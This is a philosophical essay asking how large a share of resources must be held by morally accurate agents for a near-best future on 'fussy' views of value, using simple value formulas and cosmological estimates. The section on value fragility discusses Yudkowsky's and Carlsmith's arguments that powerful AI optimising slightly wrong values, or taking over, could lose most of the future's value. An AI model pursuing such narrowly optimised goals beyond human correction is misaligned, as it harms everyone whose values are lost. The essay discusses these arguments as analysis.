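# Do Fussy Views of Value Require Nearly Everyone to Be Morally Right?

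## What counts as a near-best future and as being morally right

A view of value ranks possible futures from worse to better and implies how much better one is than another. In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) divided such views into easygoing ones, on which a wide range of futures come close to the best that humanity could achieve, and fussy ones, on which few do. They argued that most plausible views are fussy, and that a civilisation could avoid disaster, grow enormously rich and still lose most of the value within its reach. This raises the question of how many people have to hold correct moral views, and act on them, before things go nearly as well as they could.

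In "common-sense utopia", one of their examples, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond it, and all of them are wonderfully happy. They are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. They choose among many cultures and communities, science advances without endangering the world, bargaining has replaced war, Earth is a natural paradise again, and animals and non-biological beings suffer very little. Now suppose that a tenth of these people, ten billion of them, are mistaken about what is valuable. Perhaps they think that only pleasure counts, when knowledge and friendship count too. Nobody is cruel or miserable. Does their mistake make this future less valuable? If so, does the future lose a tenth of its value, nearly all of it, or an amount too small to matter?

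### A scale for the value of futures

Moorhouse and MacAskill measure how good a future is on a scale with a best feasible future at the top. They define this as a future at least as good as the 99.99th percentile of the ways things could go, so it would be exceptionally good but not necessarily perfect.

Ranking futures by percentile requires a probability distribution, and the ranking depends on which one is used. MacAskill (2025) explains his choice in a footnote to *Better Futures*, the collected edition of the essays. If the distribution were the reader's own, she could never discover that she had been wrong about how good a best feasible future is. If it changed with events, a reform that improved every possible outcome would also raise the bar, and nobody would get any closer to it. He therefore uses a "pseudo-objective" distribution, meaning the probabilities that someone would assign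 if they were far better informed than we are but still didn't know how chaotic processes would turn out. Futures are also ranked separately for each moral view, so a hedonist's best feasible future may look nothing like an environmentalist's.

A best feasible future gets the value 1. Extinction, in which the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor replaces it, gets 0. Gambles fix the rest. To find the value of some future F on a given view, compare two prospects: F for certain, or a gamble with probability p of a best feasible future and extinction otherwise. Adjust p until the view ranks the two as equally good. The value of F is that p:

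v(F) = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

Suppose someone judges a guarantee of common-sense utopia to be exactly as good as a 30% chance of a best feasible future with a 70% chance of extinction, so that common-sense utopia has a value of 0.3 on her view. She must then rank even a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction above the guarantee, because the coin toss is worth 0.5. Someone else might give up the guarantee only for at least a 95% chance of the best feasible future, and for him common-sense utopia has a value of 0.95. The two may agree on every fact about common-sense utopia, and agree that it is wonderful, but disagree about how much better a future could be.

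A mostly-great future has at least 50% of the value of a best feasible future. A near-best future, or "eutopia", has at least 90%. Common-sense utopia is therefore near-best for the second person but not even mostly great for the first. Both thresholds are conventions. Moorhouse and MacAskill say there is "nothing magical" about 50%, since a rise from 10% to 20% adds as much value as a rise from 45% to 55%, or from 90% to 100%. Reaching the 90% threshold could require nearly everyone to be right even if reaching the 50% threshold does not, so an estimate of how many people must be right means little without knowing which threshold it uses.

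The scale also shows that fussy views have an implication that is hard to accept. If common-sense utopia is worth less than 0.5, then a gamble with a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction is better than common-sense utopia for certain. This is true even if the good outcome is only at the bottom of the near-best range, since the gamble is then worth 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Moorhouse and MacAskill grant that this is not intuitively obvious, though they end up thinking that many futures which seem wonderful do fall short in this way. But MacAskill points out that a person can hope for the gamble, in the sense of judging it the more valuable prospect, and still think it very wrong to take such a risk on other people's behalf.

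The method works only for views that rank any two prospects against each other, and do so consistently enough to satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory. MacAskill calls the first requirement "very substantive". Someone who thinks that a future of wise scholars and a future of blissful machines are incomparable, with neither one better and the two not equal, may be unable to assign a number to either. For her, the method gives no definite answer to how many people must be right before 90% of the value is safe.

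### Fussy and easygoing views

Moorhouse and MacAskill define fussiness by how likely mostly-great futures are on a given view. They consider all the ways the future could go if humanity survives and people make no more serious effort than they do today to bring about the very best outcomes, whatever those may be. A view is fussy if mostly-great futures are very unlikely under those conditions, and they suggest a threshold of 1%. The likelier mostly-great futures are, the more easygoing the view, so fussiness is a matter of degree and the 1% threshold is another convention.

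A view can be easygoing because flaws take away little value, or because value has a low ceiling that a civilisation can approach with a small part of the resources available. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine an "easygoing liberal" who cares that people get to live the lives they want and does not much mind what they choose. Abundance and freedom are basically enough for him, so common-sense utopia is at least mostly great. A total utilitarian, who adds up the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, is much harder to please, because common-sense utopia stays near one star and a galaxy of flourishing lives could be billions of times more valuable.

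The definition concerns futures and their probabilities and doesn't specify a number of agents. It even sets aside the people whose number is in question, because it describes a world in which hardly anyone is seriously trying to find and promote the best. The fact that few futures are mostly great doesn't by itself imply anything about how many people would have to be right for one of them to come about.

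Narrow targets differ widely in how many people it takes to hit them. As Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the sequel to *No Easy Eutopia*, observes, very few ways of shaping metal yield a machine that flies, yet powered flight is common because designers aimed at it. A small team could design such a machine even if most of their neighbours had false beliefs about lift. Complete silence in a full concert hall is also improbable, but it requires the whole audience to cooperate, because a single cough spoils it.

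So it helps to keep three questions apart:

- How narrow is the target? That is, how rarely would mostly-great futures arise if nobody seriously pursued the best?
- How nearly right must each agent be, before the resources that agent directs do much good?
- How many agents must be right?

How precisely people must be right about value is a separate question from how many people must be right. A view might require people to identify one particular kind of experience out of an astronomical number, but require this of only half the population, because that half would produce half the value whatever the others did. On another view, everyone could have just a rough idea of the good, provided that no one did anything terrible.

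The essays don't say how many people must be morally right to reach a near-best future. Forethought argues that, if there are no objective moral facts, "not enough people" would converge on the views that a narrow target requires. MacAskill writes that hitting a narrow target would be a coincidence "unless enough people were explicitly trying to hit it". Both claims may well be true, but the narrowness of the target doesn't determine how many people are enough.

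### What being right involves

To be morally right in the sense that affects how the future goes, an agent must have true beliefs about what is good, be motivated by them, and use her resources accordingly. Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss digital beings, minds that run on computers and may one day far outnumber biological ones. Suppose that such beings have moral claims, but society treats them as property. The people in charge might have mistaken moral beliefs, or have correct ones and not care. They might care, but have talked themselves into a convenient falsehood about what the beings are like. Or some people might know the truth and want to act on it, but lose to a majority that does not. The beings fare equally badly in all these cases.

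To describe motivation, Forethought borrows a distinction from philosophy. Suppose Alice works to help the poor and believes that this is the best thing she can do. If she would carry on unchanged after learning that something else was better, her motivation to do good is *de re* ("of the thing"), meaning that she is attached to a particular cause, which she happens to think best. If she would change course, her motivation is *de dicto* ("of what is said"), meaning that she wants to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be, and so has a reason to find out. MacAskill compares this to a man who asks to speak to the manager, either because the manager is his friend and he wants that particular person, or because he has a complaint and wants whoever holds the job.

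Motivation by the good de dicto has a poor reputation among philosophers, some of whom call it fetishistic (MacAskill refers here to Bernard Williams). They think a decent person helps a friend for the friend's sake, without first consulting the general good. MacAskill replies that if the target is narrow, society is unlikely to hit it by coincidence, without some people aiming at the good as such. This doesn't quite meet the objection, which is about character, but it doesn't need to, since what matters for the value of the future is how resources are used. A person who loved exactly the right things for their own sake, and never thought about goodness as such, would use her resources as well as the most conscientious inquirer, but she would be very lucky. If the most valuable things are strange, or if nobody has thought of them yet, few people will be that lucky, and most of those who come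 to value the right things will have done so by trying to find out what is good.

Forethought calls the most hopeful case WAM-convergence, short for widespread, accurate and motivational convergence. In this case, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power come to understand what makes the future good and become significantly motivated to promote it, de dicto. "Reasonably good conditions" excludes major obstacles, such as an early and irreversible decision that puts a mostly-great future out of everyone's reach. Forethought assumes that WAM-convergence would then bring about a mostly-great future. Even if that makes WAM-convergence sufficient, it may not be necessary, and Forethought puts more hope in a minority that gets things right and bargains with everyone else. Its sufficiency is also open to doubt. "Most people" could mean 60%, and if a trace of bad outweighs any amount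 of good, the other 40% could easily spoil the result.

### Counting by resources

WAM-convergence concerns only people with power, and this restriction matters. Forethought notes that if convergence is likely enough, even a global dictatorship could have a good chance of ending well, because the dictator would work out what is valuable, come to want it, and mostly succeed. A surprising number of readers of early drafts believed this. In such a world, billions of subjects could be wrong about ethics without making the future much worse, because none of them would decide anything.

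The same goes for the ten billion mistaken citizens of common-sense utopia. If everyone there is equally wealthy, they direct a tenth of all resources. If they own little beyond their homes, they might direct a thousandth. If they include the owners of most star systems beyond our own, they could direct nearly everything. Such inequality is not far-fetched. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that giving resources in space to whoever reaches them first might leave those resources with very few owners.

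The relevant quantity is therefore the accurate share, which is the fraction of all resources controlled by agents who hold accurate moral views and act on them. "Agents" includes AI systems as well as people, because MacAskill allows that AI systems might run a society and converge on the right view themselves. Weighting by resources is a simplification, since a small group with a veto, or with the means to do great harm, can have influence far out of proportion to its resources.

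Talk of accuracy need not presuppose moral realism, the view that there are facts about value which do not depend on what anyone thinks. MacAskill suggests that an antirealist can read "the correct moral view" as the preferences she would have after some ideal process of reflection. Forethought also considers a cruder reading, on which one outcome is better than another if and only if you prefer it now, so other people become accurate by coming to share your present preferences. The idealised reading is more attractive because it allows that you could be wrong too.

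On either reading, the accurate share depends on whose ideals are the standard. Two antirealists with different ideals might assess the same population, and one might find that agents who share her ideals control 80% of its resources while the other finds that agents who share his control 2%. Forethought takes antirealism to make widespread convergence much less likely, because people who reflect by different methods, from different starting points, have little to lead them to the same views. But antirealism does not change the share that a given view *requires*. If hedonism requires nine-tenths of all resources to go to producing bliss, it does so whether hedonism is a fact or somebody's considered preference.

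Moorhouse and MacAskill compare trying to reach a near-best future to a voyage to an uninhabited island. The expedition is more likely to succeed if the island is large, near and easy to see. It also helps to have good navigation and smaller boats to send ahead, so that not everyone aboard has to reach the island. On a fussy view the island is small and far off, but how many boats must land depends on the expedition's purpose. If the purpose is to plant a flag, one boat is enough. If it is to keep the island free of rats, one careless boat can ruin the effort. If it is to settle as much of the island as possible, each boat that lands adds to the settlement, and when a boat goes astray the expedition loses only what that boat was carrying.

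## Views that add up value region by region

On a linear view of value, the most value a civilisation can achieve grows in proportion to its resources. Total utilitarianism is the standard example, since it holds that a second galaxy of flourishing people adds as much value as the first, and the ten-billionth adds just as much.

Linear views work this way because they are separable. Divide a future into regions of space and time, and let v₁, v₂ and so on stand for the value of what happens in each. On a separable view the value of the whole is

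V = v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ

and no term depends on any other. A total utilitarian who wants to know how much a planet of happy people adds to the world has to examine only that planet. It makes no difference whether the next galaxy is empty or full of people who are happier still. Moorhouse and MacAskill hold that linear views, and only linear views, have this property at large enough scales.

The restriction to large scales exists because regions affect each other. Two planets may support more than twice as much wellbeing as one, since their inhabitants can specialise and trade. MacAskill assumes that such gains eventually level off and that large enough regions of the universe are much alike, so that doubling the resources roughly doubles the achievable value. Separability is a claim about how to add up value given what happens in each region, so it allows for people in one region affecting people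 in another.

According to Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by MacAskill, almost every view of value violates separability. The exceptions are the total view and critical-level views, which count only the wellbeing above some positive level and subtract the shortfall of lives below it. MacAskill also lists unwelcome implications of the total view. One is that a certain billion galaxies of bliss is worse than a gamble with a one-in-ten-million chance of some sufficiently good outcome and extreme suffering across a billion billion galaxies otherwise. Another is that no use of a fixed stock of resources is better than making endless copies of a few kinds of being. He proposes a rival view on which near-duplicates of an experience add less and less value, so the value of a happy galaxy depends on how many similar ones there are.

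But the linear arithmetic also applies to some views that aren't strictly linear. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* proves that many non-additive views converge in their implications with some additive view when there are enough people whom our choices can't affect. Average utilitarianism, for example, converges with a critical-level view. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that views which cap the value of the whole universe also behave like linear ones in practice.

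### Twenty billion galaxies

Most of the universe is permanently out of reach because the expansion of space is accelerating. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) calculates that anything leaving today at the speed of light can reach a distance of at most about 16.6 billion light years, measured in coordinates that expand with space. Toby Ord calls the region inside that limit the affectable universe.

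Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that the reachable universe contains 20 billion galaxies. This fits reasonably well with the estimate in *A Map of the Universe* that radio signals from Earth will eventually pass roughly 2 × 10²¹ stars, or a hundred billion per galaxy. On a linear view, an ideal society that fills only the Milky Way achieves one 20-billionth of the value of a best feasible future, assuming that nobody else would put the other galaxies to extremely good use. A mostly-great future needs at least 10 billion galaxies, and a near-best future needs 18 billion, even if people use every one of them perfectly. Common-sense utopia, if it stays near one star, achieves at most around 5 × 10⁻²² of the value of a best feasible future.

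In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warned that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible one may sound barren, even though it could be wildly better than today's world and all the joy in it would be real.

### How large the accurate share has to be

The essays don't work out how much of the universe accurate agents have to control, but simple arithmetic can illustrate this. Suppose agents divide up all the affectable resources and each decides how to use her own portion. Accurate agents hold a share p and use it as well as possible. Everyone else holds the remaining 1 − p and uses it with value-efficiency e, meaning each unit yields e times as much value as it would in the best use. If e is 0, those resources produce no value. If e is −1, they do as much harm as the best use would do good.

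Since the view is separable, the two contributions simply add up:

V = p + (1 − p)e

Solving for p gives the accurate share that a future of value V requires:

p = (V − e) / (1 − e)

| Value-efficiency of everyone else (e) | Accurate share for a mostly-great future (V = 0.5) | Accurate share for a near-best future (V = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 44% | 89% |
| 0 | 50% | 90% |
| −1 | 75% | 95% |
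| −4 | 90% | 98% |

The last row is there because many people think suffering matters more than happiness. MacAskill tentatively estimates that someone uncertain between moral views should give bads like suffering about four to ten times the weight of goods like happiness. If everyone outside the accurate share used their resources to produce suffering as efficiently as possible, even a mostly-great future would require that share to be at least nine-tenths of all resources.

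That is an extreme assumption, but e can be negative without any cruelty. On a critical-level view, pleasant but very short lives might fall below the critical level, and each would then make the world worse. Someone who filled her galaxies with such lives, sincerely believing she was doing good, would reduce the total value.

For any fixed e, each percentage point of resources that passes from accurate to inaccurate agents reduces value by the same amount, 1 − e percentage points, so value doesn't drop suddenly at any point. If the ten billion citizens of common-sense utopia who are mistaken about what is valuable control a tenth of its resources and achieve nothing with them, that society loses a tenth of the value it would otherwise have had. If their portion is a tenth as good as it could be (e = 0.1), the loss is 9%. Twice as many mistaken citizens, with twice the resources, would double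 the loss.

Linear views are still fussy. When hardly anyone seriously pursues the best, p is close to 0, so V is close to e, and the future is mostly great only if ordinary uses of resources are at least half as good as the best use. Moorhouse and MacAskill think they would fall far short, because the best uses are probably far better than almost all others. Few uses are therefore good enough, but only half of the resources have to go to them.

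Their statements of the condition vary. In one summary they write that for a mostly-great future "almost all available resources need to be used", and used in a very specific way. Elsewhere they require only that most resources be used this way. The weaker statement is right, since half of the resources, put to their best use, already yield half the value. Something like near-unanimity, weighted by resources, is necessary only for the 90% line.

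Even that depends on what a best feasible future looks like. The table assumes that all resources go to their best use in such a future, but a future at the 99.99th percentile may fall short of that. Suppose moral agreement is so hard to reach that, even at that percentile, only 60% of resources go to their best use and the rest achieve nothing. Then an accurate share of 54% is enough for a near-best future, and 30% is enough for a mostly-great one. Pessimism about whether people will ever agree therefore lowers the required share, but only by lowering the benchmark, which doesn't make the future any better.

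### Mistakes that spread

The formula assumes that each agent is responsible only for what happens with her own resources. In reality, people with mistaken moral views might also invade their neighbours or convert them.

There are physical reasons to think that moral errors would mostly stay where they arise once a civilisation has spread out. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that star systems may be easier to defend than to attack, in which case whoever settles a system first could keep it permanently. The expansion of space also eventually carries every colony out of contact if it lies outside the Local Group, the small cluster of galaxies that gravity holds together with our own. The reasoning in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* implies that the home galaxy and such a colony can exchange messages only a limited number of times. After that,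 a moral error in the colony can't spread to the home galaxy, but nobody at home can correct it either.

Errors could spread much more easily before the settlers leave, when everyone lives around one star. Suppose that each unit of resources in the wrong hands also destroys s units of value elsewhere. Then

V = p + (1 − p)(e − s)

which is the original formula with a lower value-efficiency. If mistaken agents achieve nothing at home and destroy one unit abroad for each unit they hold, the required shares are the 75% and 95% from the table's row for e = −1. Spillovers raise the demand, but there is still no cliff so long as the damage grows in proportion to the resources behind it. A small group that could end civilisation would break the proportion, but it would do so on almost any view of value.

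Collective decisions are a less dramatic and perhaps likelier exception. Suppose that instead of dividing up the galaxies, people choose a single plan for all of them by majority vote, with votes in proportion to wealth. If 51% of the votes are accurate, everything goes to the best use, but if only 49% are, the mistaken majority's plan is applied everywhere. The loss is no longer proportional, and the accurate share needed for a near-best future falls from nine-tenths to just over half. The theory of value is the same in both cases, so whether losses stay proportional depends partly on how people divide control.

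### Resources that nobody uses

The arithmetic so far also assumes that someone claims every galaxy. If people claim only a fraction c of the affectable resources, and the rest stays barren, then

V = c × [p + (1 − p)e]

where p is now the accurate share of what people have claimed. With c = 0.8 the most that a civilisation can achieve is 0.8, so a near-best future is out of reach even if everyone is right. A mostly-great future then requires an accurate share of 62.5% when e is 0. If c is below a half, no amount of moral agreement is enough for a mostly-great future.

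People might leave galaxies alone on principle. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that, on some environmentalist or suffering-focused views, the only good outcome might be to keep most of the accessible cosmos as an eternal nature preserve. If people with such views leave only their own share untouched, a total utilitarian can count them as agents with a value-efficiency of 0. If they persuade the world to adopt a treaty against settling other stars, c falls almost to zero, and what anyone else believes hardly matters. Indifference could have the same effect. A society may be content with one solar system because growing larger wouldn't make any existing person better off, and it may never notice that, by the standards of a linear view, it is giving up nearly all the value it could have.

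The fraction also depends on engineering. The distance a ship can ever cover at a constant speed is proportional to that speed, so ships that travel at 80% of the speed of light can reach 80% as far as light can. If galaxies are spread evenly through space, the number within reach is proportional to the cube of that distance, so these ships can reach about 51% of the galaxies that light can (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). If the best feasible future has ships that travel close to the speed of light, a civilisation limited to 80% could agree completely on the correct moral view and still barely have a mostly-great future. At half the speed of light, it would reach only an eighth of the galaxies. Departing late also reduces the number it can reach, because galaxies keep slipping out of range.

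### When value does not grow in proportion

On a superlinear view, each additional region adds more value than the one before. The worth of a region therefore depends on how many others there are, which violates separability. Moorhouse and MacAskill set these views aside as very implausible and even fussier than linear ones. They also call them "ultra-fanatical", because such views can favour accepting a high risk of extinction for a chance of settling space slightly faster.

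An exaggerated example shows why. If value rose with the hundredth power of resources, a civilisation that missed 1% of the galaxies would get 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the full value, so it would be worth accepting a 60% chance of extinction to secure the last 1%. On a milder superlinear view, where value rises with the square of the resources in their best use and all other resources achieve nothing, a mostly-great future requires an accurate share of 71% and a near-best future requires 95%.

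Value might also grow more slowly than resources, even for someone whose theory is linear. MacAskill raises this possibility about classical utilitarians, who want to maximise the balance of happiness over suffering. They could have priorities other than filling the reachable galaxies with as much happiness as possible. They might try to maximise the probability of producing an infinite amount of value. They might attempt acausal trade, in which two civilisations that can't communicate each do something for the other because each predicts that the other will do the same. Or, if our world is a simulation, they might try to bargain with whoever runs it. In each case they would start with the most promising method or the most valuable trading partner, so later resources would accomplish less than earlier ones.

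MacAskill replies that such a view would still be very fussy, because a civilisation would have to optimise for something specific and unusual, such as acausal trade, and would be unlikely to do that by accident. He also doubts that the returns diminish. If people can create infinite value, more of it is still better under some ways of representing infinities, and a classical utilitarian would again want to use every galaxy. He leaves the matter for further investigation.

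His first reply defends the claim that the target is narrow, but it doesn't show that many people have to aim at it. Suppose that value rises with the square root of the resources put to their best use, and that other resources do neither good nor harm. Then an accurate share of 25% is enough for a mostly-great future, and 81% is enough for a near-best one. If returns diminish so fast that the first 1% of resources secures nearly all the worthwhile trades, an accurate share of 1% could be nearly enough, even though almost no civilisation would think of making those trades unless someone in it had worked out that they were worthwhile.

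## How nearly right each agent has to be

The shares in the previous section are based on the assumption that accurate agents put their resources to the best possible use, but hardly anyone will be that accurate. Someone can hold the right general theory of value and still be slightly wrong about which lives or experiences are best. Whether she counts toward the accurate share depends on how much less value she produces because of that mistake.

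Suppose people who are nearly right achieve a fraction a of what the best use of their resources would yield, and everyone else achieves nothing. On a linear view, the formula V = p + (1 − p)e then becomes V = p × a, so nearly right people must control a share V/a of resources. If a is 0.95, they need 95% of resources for a near-best future and 53% for a mostly-great one, compared with 90% and 50% if a were 1. If a is 0.8, a near-best future is impossible even if everyone is nearly right, and if a is below 0.5, so is a mostly-great one.

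### Why a near miss might be costly

Moorhouse and MacAskill think *a* is probably low for most ways of being slightly wrong. Their argument starts from separability, the assumption that each region adds to total value independently. If that holds, then barring an unlikely exact tie, one arrangement of matter and energy yields more value per unit of resources than any other, and the best future contains as many copies of it as possible. The arrangement could be a planet whose history lasts for an epoch, or a moment of simple bliss on a computer as small as a sugar cube. For utilitarians who care only about pleasure and pain, it is what Forethought, borrowing Carl Shulman's word, calls "hedonium".

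The second premise is that there are astronomically many other things a civilisation could do with the same resources. The third is that value-efficiency has a fat-tailed distribution across these uses, meaning that the best uses achieve far more than the typical one, much as the largest fortunes are far bigger than the typical fortune. If so, only a small fraction of uses achieve even half as much as the best use, and Forethought adds in a footnote that the vast majority of possible uses seem to have essentially no value at all. A civilisation then loses most of what it could have had unless it devotes most of its resources to almost exactly the right kinds of thing.

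Moorhouse and MacAskill state their claim about *likely* uses, so the third premise has to hold for the uses people would actually choose. The number of possible uses therefore supports the premise less than it seems to. Nearly all possible strings of letters are gibberish, but most books aren't, because writers don't choose letters at random, and people don't choose uses of galaxies at random either.

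Even then, a fat tail mainly concerns how far the best use exceeds a typical one, and an agent who is nearly right wouldn't choose a typical use. Physics presumably puts some ceiling on value-efficiency. Billions of uses might come within 1% of that ceiling and still be a tiny fraction of the astronomically many possible uses. An agent who searches in roughly the right area could then miss the best use and lose almost no value.

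Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that a person who is merely unsure whether value-efficiency is fat-tailed should have a fat-tailed distribution in expectation. The mathematics is sound. If she gives 90% credence to a thin tail and 10% to a fat one, the fat one accounts for nearly all the probability she assigns to extreme values. She therefore has a reason to take the fat-tailed case seriously when the stakes are high. But she still thinks the tail is 90% likely to be thin, so she has no reason to think that near misses probably lose much of the value.

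### Evidence that value is so unequal

Much of the support for the third premise comes from analogy. Wealth, the size of cities, the popularity of creative works and the citations of scientific papers all have fat-tailed distributions, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think the same is true of the cost-effectiveness of global health programmes. Citations are a poor guide, because scientists tend to cite what others have already cited, and a paper with a thousand times as many citations as another needn't be a thousand times as good. Health programmes are a better match, since they too involve benefit per unit of cost. But these programmes differ from one another in how cheaply they deliver something that nearly everyone already values. A donor who picks a bad one has usually made a factual mistake, so the comparison is weak evidence about how much is lost by being wrong about value itself.

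Reports of extraordinary experiences bear on the question more directly. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Fyodor Dostoevsky said of the moments before his epileptic seizures that one could trade ten years of life for a few seconds of such bliss. If we take him literally and count "a few seconds" as ten, each second of bliss was worth about thirty million seconds of ordinary life. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that either man would have made the trade, but they think the passages reflect how extreme the experiences were. They add that the two men had very similar brains, and that larger or more complex minds might be capable of far better experiences. That may be so, but a seizure that fills someone with a sense of overwhelming significance could also distort his judgement of its value.

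Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, tried to measure such differences. They hypothesize that the most intense pleasures and pains open to people are at least a hundred times as intense as the mildest. In 2019 they surveyed people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and discarded 13 of the 110 responses as likely from bots or not serious. The remaining 97 people recalled their most pleasurable and most painful experiences, rated them on a slider from 0 to 10, and then said how many times as intense the top experience was as the second most intense.

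The median answer was a ratio of two, for both pleasure and pain. Six or seven doublings make a hundredfold range, and the researchers think it plausible that at least that many steps separate the mildest experiences from the most intense. In their simulations, a heavy-tailed distribution of experiences fitted the answers better than a normal distribution did, as one would expect if the answers are accurate. With the normal distribution they used, the highest of a hundred draws typically exceeds the next by only about 5%.

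The accuracy of the answers is less clear. More than 85% of respondents whose answers could be compared described a larger ratio than their slider ratings implied. Someone might rate two experiences 10 and 8, which implies a ratio of 1.25, and then say the first was twice as intense. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that people squeeze extreme experiences into the top of the scale. But people also say "twice as good" loosely, and the researchers acknowledge that respondents may exaggerate, struggle with ratios or misremember which experience came second. They present the survey as a pilot and recommend a larger one.

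Even taken at face value, a ratio of two has mixed implications for fussiness. Suppose that only intensity matters and that every experience takes the same resources to produce. A civilisation that mistook the typical respondent's second-best pleasure for the best, and filled the universe with it, would then achieve half the possible value, which is right at the threshold of a mostly-great future. That is a large loss for a small error, but far from losing nearly everything. The survey also asked about human memories, whereas the argument depends on the best experience any mind could have and the resources needed to run such a mind.

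### Two utilitarians who want different things

Forethought imagines two people who both come to accept classical utilitarianism, and who may even agree that whatever performs the right computations is conscious. They still have to settle what happiness is, which sizes and types of brain or machine produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best. Forethought calls open questions like these "free parameters". The candidates for the best experience include some that nobody has ever had, or that a person couldn't have and remain the same person. If there are no objective facts about which is best, the two would have to rely on shared human preferences to arrive at the same answer. Forethought compares this to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack.

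Call the two utilitarians Ada and Ben. Ada wants to fill the reachable universe with vast numbers of tiny minds experiencing something like the peace of deep meditation. Ben prefers something like the rapture of first love, which requires larger minds. Let x be the value-efficiency of Ben's favourite experience by Ada's standards, and assume for simplicity that hers has the same value-efficiency by his. If they divide the galaxies equally, each gets a future worth 0.5 + 0.5x. At x = 0.8 that is 0.9, so both have a near-best future and their disagreement hardly matters. At x = 0.01 it is 0.505, which only just counts as mostly great for each of them. If Ben controls everything in that second case, Ada gets 1% of the value she hoped for, even though they share a moral theory.

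The haystack comparison makes it plausible that Ada and Ben would choose different experiences, but it doesn't show that x is low. Two wine lovers asked to name the best bottle in the world will almost certainly name different ones, yet each would be delighted to drink the other's. Forethought's conclusion requires value to fall steeply as experiences become less like each person's favourite. This is the fat-tail premise again, applied to Ada's and Ben's own preferences. Human pleasures may overlap enough that each would rate the other's choice highly. Or the extremes of pleasure that advanced technology could produce may have so little in common that neither would recognise the other's as pleasure worth having.

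Some of their disagreements are factual. Which machine produces a given experience with the fewest resources is an engineering question, and both would want to know the answer. But if antirealism is true, there may be no answer that both must accept about which experience is better. Outside utilitarianism there are more such questions: which theory of wellbeing is right, whether anything besides wellbeing matters, how to trade different goods off against each other, and, if some goods have diminishing returns, exactly how fast the returns diminish.

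### Is value fragile?

The worry that small moral errors could be ruinous predates these essays. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky writes about powerful artificial minds and argues that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by a goal system that reliably inherits human values in detail. He imagines a mind that has almost all human values but lacks our dislike of repetition. It might replay one highly optimised experience until the end of time. A second mind wants the feelings of discovery, love and friendship, but doesn't care whether it has discovered anything or has any friends. A third cares about everything except subjective experience, and makes real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky isn't sure that this is possible. He claims that there is more than one value whose loss alone would be fatal, but not that this is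 true of every value.

All three minds lack a whole ingredient of value, and all three pursue what is left without restraint. Yudkowsky is much more relaxed about other differences, and would be happy with a galaxy of strange beings who pursue pleasures he couldn't empathise with. So on his view, people could differ enormously in their tastes and all be nearly right, provided none of them had lost something essential. Linear utilitarianism leaves less room for differences in taste, because it ranks one arrangement above all others and recommends endless copies of it. By Yudkowsky's standards, those copies would be a disaster of the first kind.

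*On the fragility of values*, a reply to these arguments, considers an agent who has all the right values plus an irrelevant goal. Such an agent could still run a good world, as long as pursuing the irrelevant goal never sets back the right values by much. The post concludes that values are fairly robust once someone has fully defined them, and fragile only while someone is still trying to. That seems correct if the extra goal is a splendid house, since one house uses few resources. But if the agent wants as many statues of herself as possible, and values each galaxy more as statues than as flourishing lives, she will turn every galaxy into statues. Adding a goal is harmless only if the goal is easily satisfied or the agent doesn't care about it very much.

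A commenter on *On the fragility of values* objected that the modern world emits vast amounts of carbon dioxide although nobody is trying to maximise emissions, so a future might contain plenty of something good that nobody specifically pursued. This is a fair point about quantity, but it is less reassuring if the best uses of resources are far better than the rest, because producing value as a by-product is unlikely to be anywhere near as efficient as the best way of producing it.

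Katja Grace, who studies risks from AI, questioned in 2019 whether even a slight gap between a description of the good and the truth would lose us everything. She pointed out that AI systems might take on a larger role gradually, while people continued to modify them. In that case, the value lost depends on how strongly a mistake affects the future and how strongly people can counteract it, so a small error that someone can correct the next year matters much less than the same error made permanent in every galaxy.

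*Value fragility and AI takeover* (Carlsmith 2024) defines value fragility as the claim that slightly different value systems tend to lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimisation. The definition is not limited to machines, and Carlsmith notes that the theoretical arguments apply quite generally and, without further empirical assumptions, could easily apply to differences between human value systems. Carlsmith had already argued this in *An even deeper atheism*. One of the arguments is that two measures that usually go together diverge at the extremes. Healthier people tend to be happier, for instance, but the healthiest person alive is probably not the happiest. Similarly, two people might agree about nearly every choice they face today and disagree completely about what to do with a billion galaxies.

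The best reply is that most people don't want to optimise that hard. They want many things, and they'd stop well before sacrificing all the others for one. Two such people could disagree slightly about value and still build futures that each of them liked. This weakens the case for fragility between humans, but it helps little on a fussy linear view. If the best uses of resources are far better than ordinary ones, people who hold back stay in broad agreement but achieve only a small part of the value they could have. If they optimise as hard as they can, they may achieve a great deal by their own standards but very little by each other's. Moderate people avoid this dilemma only if moderate uses of resources are fairly close to the best, and on most linear views they probably aren't.

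### Errors that reflection corrects and errors it magnifies

People may not need to be nearly right at the outset, as long as they keep thinking. Forethought grants that much moral disagreement is really about facts. Two people may disagree about whether to legalise euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Other disagreements come from what Forethought calls "transparent" errors in reasoning, which people recognise once somebody points them out. More evidence and better advice, perhaps from superintelligent AI, should remove many mistakes of both kinds.

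But reflection may also make people's views diverge. Forethought compares it to a walk. Two people who start from the same spot must still be close together after ten metres, whichever way they went, but they may be very far apart after a hundred miles. If their headings differ by one degree, they are about 17 centimetres apart after ten metres and nearly three kilometres apart after a hundred miles. Forethought pictures reflection as at least partly a random walk, in which people change direction as they go. Their typical separation then grows more slowly, with the square root of the number of steps, but a walk ten thousand times as long still leaves them about a hundred times as far apart.

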